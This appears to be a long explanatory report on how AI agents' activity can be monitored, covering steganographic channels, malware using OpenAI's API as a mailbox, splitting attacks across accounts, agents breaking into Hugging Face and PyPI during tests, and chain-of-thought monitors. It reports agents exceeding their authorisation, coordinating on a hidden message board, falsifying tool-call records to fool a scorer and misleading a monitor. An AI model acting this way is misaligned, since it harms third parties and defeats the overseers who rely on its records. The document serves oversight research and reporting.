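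Rewriting is riskier for agents because a paraphrased shell command or file path will probably fail, even though a paraphrased summary may be as useful as the original. Dimgba and Williams tested conversational and technical answers, not tool calls, and used only language models to measure the effect on quality. The defender also needs the unencrypted text, which an on-path observer doesn't have.

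### Looking for the effect instead of the message

Anwar and colleagues suggest watching what the receiver does with a message. Strange wording is a poor guide to whether text hides something, because text with hidden content can look entirely normal. OpenAI's o3 sometimes uses words oddly in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is encoded reasoning or a harmless quirk.

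Their method compares the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task, with and without the message. The researchers define the steganographic gap as

gap = (receiver's gain from the message) − (sentinel's gain from the message)

Suppose both models solve 40 per cent of a set of problems unaided. With the message, the receiver solves 70 per cent and the sentinel 50. Their gains are 30 and 10 points. The gap is 20 points, so two-thirds of the message's benefit is available only to the receiver, which knows the code.

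This could expose even a perfectly secure channel, because it uses evidence that Cachin's observer doesn't have. In controlled experiments, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor. But the auditor has to guess which task the hidden information helps with. For example, a message that helps an agent find a password would produce no gap on a mathematics test. The sentinel must also be similar in ability to the agent, since a weaker model might benefit less even from a message with nothing hidden in it. The method requires running both models on the message, which someone who only records encrypted packets can't do.

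### Malware that used OpenAI's API as a mailbox

Criminals and spies can hide their messages without subtle wording by sending them to a destination that already looks normal. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes malware that did this. Microsoft's incident-response team found it in July 2025 in an organisation's network, where the attackers had been for several months, apparently for espionage.

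The malware used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants, only to store and relay messages. The attackers left commands in an OpenAI account, and the malware collected them, ran them on the infected machine and posted the results back to the same account. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled the account and the key that the attackers are believed to have used. The companies' review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used any models.

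To someone watching the network, the connection to OpenAI could have looked like an employee using an approved tool. The observer would have been wrong to conclude from the destination that a model was answering questions or directing an agent. Looking for agent-like behaviour might have made the mistake worse, because the program contacted a model provider and ran commands between messages, as an agent would.

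The malware's traffic might have been distinguishable from an agent's because it contained no streamed answers, but Microsoft published no traffic recordings to test this.

The attackers had also encrypted the commands and results before sending them. OpenAI could remove the TLS encryption, as it does for every customer, but would still have found unreadable text inside. Simmons's warden would have punished the prisoners just for sending unreadable text. A company with many customers can't easily do the same, because developers send encoded data for many legitimate reasons.

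Microsoft's investigators found the malware through evidence on the machines. They noticed that Visual Studio programs, which are ordinary developer tools, were loading unusual files, and they found SesameOp when they searched for more cases. To help other companies look for similar activity, Microsoft published a database query that lists which programs on a company's machines contact OpenAI's API, how often and on how many days. A system utility that contacts OpenAI every day would deserve more scrutiny than a browser or a known coding assistant.

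## What can be read from an agent's API calls once they are decrypted

OpenAI couldn't read the commands that SesameOp stored on its servers because the attackers had encrypted them separately. Most agents don't add a second layer, so anyone who can remove the TLS encryption from an agent's model calls can read the user's question, the files the agent has opened and the commands the model returns for it to run. The purpose of the work may still be unclear, as two investigations by Anthropic show.

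### Who can read the calls

The model provider can read every call it receives, and so can any gateway or relay that forwards the call. A company can read its staff's calls by placing an inspection proxy between its machines and the internet.

1. The company installs its own root certificate on its laptops, so that their software trusts any server whose identity the company has signed for.
2. When an agent connects to a model's API, the proxy answers in the provider's place and presents a certificate signed by the company.
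3. The agent encrypts its request for the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, can record it, and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection.

Decrypting traffic with a substitute certificate works only on machines the company manages, and some programs reject the certificate. It also exposes employees' other traffic, such as their online banking, unless the company exempts it. A company that wants to read only model calls can send those through its own gateway and leave the rest encrypted.

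| Reader | Calls it can read | Calls it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All customers' calls to its own models | Calls to other providers |
| Gateway or relay | Its customers' calls, to any provider it serves | Calls that go around it |
| Company that decrypts traffic | Calls from its own machines, to any provider | Calls from machines it doesn't manage |

An organisation that inspects its own traffic can miss calls made with its stolen API key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If they called the API from their own machines, those calls would not have appeared in the traffic of the key owner's staff. The provider received them mixed with the owner's legitimate calls.

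Users of a relay also depend on its honesty. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. One customer's requests contained internal code and working login details from several Chinese companies. Someone watching that customer's connection would have seen traffic to Moonshot and wrongly concluded that Kimi was answering. Other intermediaries saved their customers' exchanges with Claude and sold them as training data.

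### What is in a call

A request sent late in a task can contain nearly the whole task: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The response adds the exact arguments of any new tool call. The provider also knows which account sent the request, the IP address it came from and how the customer pays.

Tool descriptions can show what an agent is equipped to do, such as scan networks and test passwords or read a calendar, even before it uses the tools. They don't show whether anyone authorised the work.

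### What is missing

A tool result is whatever text the agent's software sends back. The provider can't check the disk to confirm, for example, that a file reported as deleted is gone.

The model's own account of its work is even less reliable. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers it was working for. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so counting the successes it reported would have overestimated the damage.

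The user's purpose may depend on facts that never appear in an API call. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic writes that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. The instructions told Claude never to admit to being automated, but a role-play app might do that too. The calls didn't show that the studio advertised its service as fully human.

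### An espionage campaign in small pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but doesn't publish the evidence.

To disguise the work, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, which each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The framework gave these jobs to separate Claude sub-agents, tracked the whole attack and combined the results, so no sub-agent had to be told what its job was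 for.

This worked long enough for the campaign to get under way. Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained. The investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them.

Anthropic concluded from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. At the peak, there were thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person can type. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a human operator then spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the findings, so the human share of the time was between 1 and 14 per cent. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the 80 to 90 per cent figure for the whole campaign.

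Far more data went into Claude than came out as text, which Anthropic takes as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information. This supporting argument is weaker because coding agents resend much of the conversation with each call, so a harmless session can have the same imbalance. Anthropic may have corrected for this, but it doesn't say so.

An on-path observer near the attackers could also have measured the pace and volume of the traffic, but only someone who could read the calls would have known that Claude was taking password data from a company's database and sorting the stolen records by intelligence value. A hired security tester would have little reason to sort the records this way, so the sorting is better evidence of espionage than any single scan or password check. But an investigator would need evidence from outside the transcript to check the attackers' claim to be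 testers.

### Sixteen million exchanges

The second investigation concerned distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

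The requests were mostly unremarkable. In an approximate example from Anthropic, the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning", as any business might. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of such prompts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

Repetition alone would be poor evidence, because an insurer that uses one prompt to process 50,000 claims also sends 50,000 near-copies of it. But an insurer has no need to spread its requests over hundreds of accounts under false identities, and its requests would be about insurance. The requests at issue concentrated on abilities valuable to someone training a model, such as coding and tool use. Some of the prompts attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete, which is useful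 mainly as training material.

Timing was further evidence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The campaign's timing also matched MiniMax's public product plans.

Anthropic relied more on metadata than on the prompts to work out who was behind the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

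In its September report, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each, where it gave a total.

| Developer | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
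| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given |
| Zhipu | none reported | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The periods differ, and Anthropic had built new detectors in the meantime, so the increase may partly reflect better detection. Outsiders have to take the attributions largely on trust because Anthropic did not publish the account data behind them. It also competes with these developers and used the February announcement to argue for export controls.

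### How splitting the work weakens the evidence

In both investigations, single requests looked innocent and the combined record did not. A simple calculation shows how quickly weak evidence can add up. Suppose each of an attacker's requests is 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary customer. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, then after *n* of them

odds that the account is malicious = starting odds × 1.2ⁿ

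Suppose also that one account in 1,000 is malicious, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. A single request barely changes those odds, but a hundred requests from one account multiply them by about 83 million, making it practically certain that the account is malicious. If the attacker spreads the hundred requests evenly over 20 accounts, each account sends only five, which multiply the odds by about 2.5. Each account then still has only a 1 in 400 chance of being malicious.

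Real requests aren't independent. A security tester's hundred requests, for example, would all look suspicious for the same innocent reason, so a provider should be much less certain than the formula suggests. Splitting requests across accounts still has an effect, and the provider can reverse it only by finding out which accounts belong together.

Resellers make that harder. Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded requests, many of them real people's work, through a network of 5,380 accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent about 56, or fewer than six a day.

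When work is split between providers, no provider can link its own calls to the ones it never received. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Its September report describes how Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of another American developer's model. Zhipu gave that model the problems and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Someone with only the Claude calls would have seen a customer marking security exercises. Providers can partly make up for this by sharing what they find, as Anthropic says it does with other AI developers and cloud companies.

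### Calls that the provider doesn't keep

A provider can compare requests over time only if it stores something about them. Under a zero-retention agreement, it doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's answers after returning the response, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) has an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review and reporting.

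The provider still processes each request in plain text, so an automated check can block an openly harmful one. But the provider can no longer compare a request's contents with those of earlier requests. It could presumably still compare account details and payment methods, which helped Anthropic identify the copying campaigns.

Customers have good reasons to want such an agreement. An agent's calls contain whatever the agent reads, which includes privileged documents at a law firm and reports of side effects at a drug company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers told the company that regulations restrict who may see such material. Stored conversations can also leak or end up in court. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cites leaks of hundreds of thousands of confidential chat logs from AI companies and a judge's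 order that made OpenAI keep conversations its users had deleted.

In its investigation of copying, Anthropic found surveillance data about an individual in Chengdu and login details for a Russian government database among the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude. The people who sent these requests had not chosen to use Claude and had no obvious way of knowing that Anthropic could read them.

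The safety case against zero retention is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default, and each time a reviewer does, the access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter.

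People can also seek out zero retention to hide their requests. Anthropic describes a platform that used a zero-retention service to conceal its customers' requests. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the customers kept using Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

The benefit of retaining data for safety is hard to judge. The two investigations show that a combined record can expose a campaign, but neither company's announcements include figures for how much more misuse it catches with 30 days of data than with none.

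### Keeping the record with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a compromise in which the customer can keep prompts and answers in its own cloud storage while the provider's automated systems search them for patterns. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026 and began rolling it out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

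Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. These systems do store information, but the customer holds it and has to do most of the investigating. This is partly an advantage for a company that wants to supervise its own agents, because the company gets a readable record of their calls to that provider without having to decrypt its staff's network traffic.

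The arrangement works better when the customer is the victim, for example of a stolen key or an agent that has exceeded its instructions, than when the customer is the culprit. Anthropic's system sends its alerts to the customer, so a company running an attack would receive the warning about it. OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert from its own system and can act on them. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its system can compare stored conversations from different customers, which it would need to do to recognise a campaign spread over thousands of accounts.

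### Calls that the operator can't read

Customers who use these systems still have to trust that nobody at the provider looks at their data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that outsiders couldn't yet check OpenAI's promise.

Confidential computing is meant to replace some of that trust with a technical guarantee. The model runs in a protected part of the server whose memory the hardware encrypts, so the server's operator can't read it. Before sending anything, the customer's software requests proof of which program is running there. The hardware signs a digest of the program, a step called remote attestation, and the customer's software compares it with the digest of a trusted version. If they match, the software encrypts the request with a key that only the protected program holds.

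The operator would then see roughly what an on-path observer sees, but would also know which account sent each request. The customer would have to trust the hardware maker and whoever had checked the program, instead of the operator.

Safety checks can still run inside the protected area and send out only a short warning. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that such designs can improve both privacy and safety, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. An update changes the program's digest, so someone has to check the new version before customers can trust it. Appeals are harder because nobody at the provider can read the calls. If the system flags a customer for attacking a bank and the customer replies that the bank hired it, the provider can't check which explanation fits the calls better. The customer can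 hand over its own copy, but a guilty customer would probably refuse or leave out the worst parts.

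## The Hugging Face break-in seen from outside and from inside

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face investigated first, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI then traced the attack from its own side, and outside researchers read what the agents had written while working. All studied the same few days, so their findings can be compared fairly directly.

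The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use it to obtain a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but let them install software through an internal server running a program called Artifactory. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck began using the Artifactory server to contact one another, and later to reach the internet. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, helped by login credentials they had found exposed online. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

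### What Hugging Face could tell

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already recognised that an autonomous agent system was behind the intrusion, because the attacker had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend from many short-lived sandboxes. The attacker's software also looked like a framework for security research.

Hugging Face did not know which language model the agents were using, and wrongly suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. About 95 per cent of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI could have trained a traffic classifier to recognise the research model.

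Hugging Face first noticed the attack through security telemetry, the monitoring data from its own systems. A language model separates real warnings from noise in this data, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't say how many of those signals came from the network.

When the investigators asked commercial models to help analyse the attacker's commands, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The providers had the full text of these requests and still misjudged their purpose. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own servers.

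### Where the 17,600 actions came from

On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. In describing their method, they mention two sources, neither of which is a recording of network traffic.

The first was a set of logs from a sandbox outside both companies. The sandbox belonged to a customer of the cloud service Modal, and the agents had taken it over as a base for the attack. Hugging Face retrieved the logs while stopping the intrusion. The second was Hugging Face's own platform logs. The investigators matched the two, which let them connect many of the attacker's actions to particular shell commands and to effects on their own machines. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads, but the investigators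 deciphered most of them with help from GLM-5.2.

A recording of the encrypted traffic couldn't have shown the commands. The traffic's destinations would have helped only a little, because some commands and results passed through datasets on Hugging Face's site, where ordinary customers also upload and download files all day.

Much of the timeline's detail is therefore due to luck, because the agents happened to leave logs on a machine that Hugging Face could get into. Otherwise the company would have had only its platform logs. The record also has gaps of unknown size. Hugging Face wrote of tens of thousands of automated actions on 16 July, but it could recover only 17,600.

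Two details in the outside account looked different after people read the agents' transcripts. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when the recovered log begins. The transcripts show the first intrusion into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so the log's earlier entries presumably record preparation elsewhere. The timeline also calls the attacker "the agent", but about 700 agents took part.

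### How the two companies connected their cases

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to agents taking the ExploitGym test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company.

According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face then confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day and, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* puts it, "filled in the part Hugging Face couldn't".

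The companies identified the attacker by matching specific credentials, a server name and an account, and they needed both sets of records to do it. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, since a criminal who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep in its research network, in which something was trying many possible connections one after another. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' heavy activity brought down the Artifactory server. The port sweep had led responders to the right agents three weeks before the alert that exposed the attack, but they underestimated what they had found.

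OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version in use by late August would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied the incident closely by then, and a monitor may do worse on an incident nobody has seen before.

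### The message board

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the agents' side of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

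The board began on 8 July, when one agent decided that its task was impossible and left a request for help on the Artifactory server. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents used the board to share discoveries, hand out work and ask one another to wait. Some set up personal mailboxes. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, others began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who wrote each message. One agent with a large budget organised much of the work, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with it.

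The agents hadn't disguised most of these messages. They wrote in heavily abbreviated English, which anyone with access to the server could have read. But someone who watched only encrypted traffic inside OpenAI would have seen agents contacting a server they had permission to use. The volume might have looked strange, as it did before the outage, but it wouldn't have shown that the agents were planning anything together.

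Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one. This coverage is good, but with a sample of 100, the true share of messages from agents in the dataset could be as low as about 95 per cent. The figure of 700 attackers is less direct because it relies on a language model's labels for the transcripts.

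The transcripts were weakest on timing, with approximate start and end times for each run but none for individual actions. The researchers estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. In about 139,000 tests of this method, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A traffic recording could have established the order of many events much more reliably.

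### Why the agents attacked

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. Hugging Face gave the same motive on 27 July. Its account doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's, which had been public for six days, and OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's timeline.

Based on the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Their reasons are as follows.

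1. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving their tasks.
2. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would examine their transcripts. They expected it to reject any flag obtained the wrong way.
3. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would help.

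OpenAI's summary of 26 August says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag. This supports the newer explanation over the first, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes an attempt to steal solutions.

The researchers also had a language model list the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. These counts are weaker evidence than the agents' reasoning about the flags, because the researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully and an agent that wanted another agent's records might have been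 after either the scorer or solutions.

The scorer that the agents feared didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so any agent with the correct flag could have submitted it and passed.

Hugging Face had little chance of discovering any of this from its own evidence. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test. An agent could have wanted these datasets whether it was looking for solutions or for clues about scoring.

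Outsiders also misjudged what the agents understood. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously. That fits Fortune's report that most of the recovered actions failed. But the transcripts contradict the article's claim that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task, and most of them joined in anyway. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, but none of them did.

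### Records that the agents falsified

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, the agents had falsified the record of one or more tool calls, so that the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the share of tool calls that were falsified must be far smaller. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

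As far as the researchers could tell, the agents were trying mainly to deceive the imaginary scorer rather than people. They did not alter their written reasoning, so the transcript still showed them preparing to falsify a tool call. Someone could therefore notice the tampering by reading the whole transcript, but not by extracting only the commands and results.

OpenAI seems to contradict this finding. It says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues contained false results. The graders and monitors may use a different log, or OpenAI may have missed these cases. The two reports appeared on the same day, and neither explains the difference.

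Outside records are useful because an agent that can falsify its own transcript may not control the logs of the company it attacks. If the transcript shows a harmless command at a moment when Hugging Face's logs show an intrusion, one of them is wrong. This check works only for actions that reached Hugging Face, so it would miss tampering that stayed inside OpenAI.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt planned to work at OpenAI's offices for two days but stayed for six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. The extra time changed their findings. On the first two visits they had at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated to contain 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They discovered the falsified tool calls only on the third visit, after they had received about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search. Until then, they had also mistaken "PHASEONE", an agent's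 name that kept appearing on the board, for a stage of some project.

Wijk and colleagues disclose that OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had used more than 100, and they had to paraphrase the rest. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They received no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

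These terms can be criticized for excluding the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The researchers also couldn't run the model that had done most of the hacking, and they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that they didn't catch for some time, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have deliberately misled them without their noticing.

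The researchers also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their judgement calls. METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work, which limits its independence even when it isn't paid. Still, the researchers disagree with OpenAI in their report about the main motive and the falsified records, so the arrangement didn't prevent unwelcome findings.

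| Date (2026) | Source | Main evidence | What it established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Security telemetry and the attacker's action log | An autonomous agent system broke in, using an unknown model |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own investigation, linked to Hugging Face's | The agents were OpenAI's and were taking a test |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's timeline, in Schneier on Security | Logs from the outside sandbox and platform logs | The sequence of about 17,600 actions |
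| 26 August | OpenAI | Internal alerts, system records and transcripts | How the two cases were linked and which warnings came earlier |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | Messages, transcripts and written reasoning | About 1,200 agents communicated, about 700 attacked, and most wanted to understand the scoring |

### Break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. The company disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September, when it published an assessment of its models' behaviour. In each case, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

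Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Checking a log of network connections is a more direct way to tell whether a supposedly offline machine has contacted the internet, but Anthropic needed the transcripts to work out what the models were doing there and why.

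In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

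Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment. Researchers edited the evidence about whether the model's situation was real, then restarted the model from various points in the transcript. Clearer signs of reality made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. If it had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, those clearer signs should have made it more cautious.

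The same method made an internal research model look worse than its transcript had suggested. The model had broken into outside accounts but stopped as soon as it realised that they were real. In most of the reruns, it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

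Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Unlike in the OpenAI case, it found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions and no coordination between agents. The victims of these attacks would have struggled to see that difference, because it depends on how the models treated their own records and instructions. The evidence for it comes from Anthropic, which trained the models and has examined only three of the four incidents in depth.

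A model's reasoning could also mislead an automated monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with the investigators.

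## What written reasoning and internal activations add

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face because the transcripts included the agents' written reasoning. Developers also use automated monitors to read this kind of reasoning, and are learning to read activations, which may contain information that a model never writes down.

### A monitor that reads the reasoning

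A reasoning model writes a working text, called its chain of thought, before it answers or requests a tool call. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out the case for reading it automatically. They published this position paper in July 2025, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The kind of monitor they describe works like this:

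1. The agent's model writes its reasoning and requests a tool call.
2. A second language model, often a less capable one, reads the reasoning along with other relevant information, such as the task and the requested action.
3. If the monitor flags the step, the system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review.

If an agent sends money to a stranger's account, an on-path observer might see a short exchange with a bank. Someone who can read the API calls sees the amount, the account and any web pages the agent read beforehand. The agent may also state the cause in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues quote the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which suggests that the instructions were planted in a web page rather than given by the user.

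A model's reasoning can reveal more than its answers because developers usually base rewards only on the final result. A model that has learned not to display bad intentions in its answers may therefore still write them in its reasoning.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning catches some kinds of misbehaviour more reliably than others. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, monitors reliably caught leading models cheating on coding tasks but had mixed results with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. This may be because cheating on a coding task takes some planning, while giving a wrong answer takes very little. Korbak and colleagues also cite research in which monitors that read the reasoning caught misbehaviour more effectively than those that saw only actions.

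False alarms are less of a problem when the software can deal with them without a person. If a monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless steps and the software responds by asking the model to try again, the agent makes about 5 per cent more model calls.

### When a model has to write things down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning may be worth monitoring. The model may need to write out its reasoning to complete a hard task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. The first reason is stronger, and it comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models.

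A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. If the model has *L* layers and writes *n* tokens of reasoning, and each layer counts as one step, then

longest chain of successive steps = L × (n + 1)

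A model with 80 layers can take 80 successive steps before it writes anything. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can take about 80,000. If a task needs more than 80 successive steps, the model therefore has to do some of the work in the text.

The argument doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning contains the part an investigator wants. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. For example, an agent with access to a company's database could delete it with one short command.

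Most earlier demonstrations of monitors failing involved questions that the model could answer without writing any reasoning, so it might have made up the reasoning after settling on an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* rules out that explanation. The researchers altered the conditions in controlled experiments to establish how much the model needed its reasoning, and found monitoring failures at all three levels of need they tested. They used four open-weight models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so the results show that such failures happen but not how often they happen in the largest commercial models.

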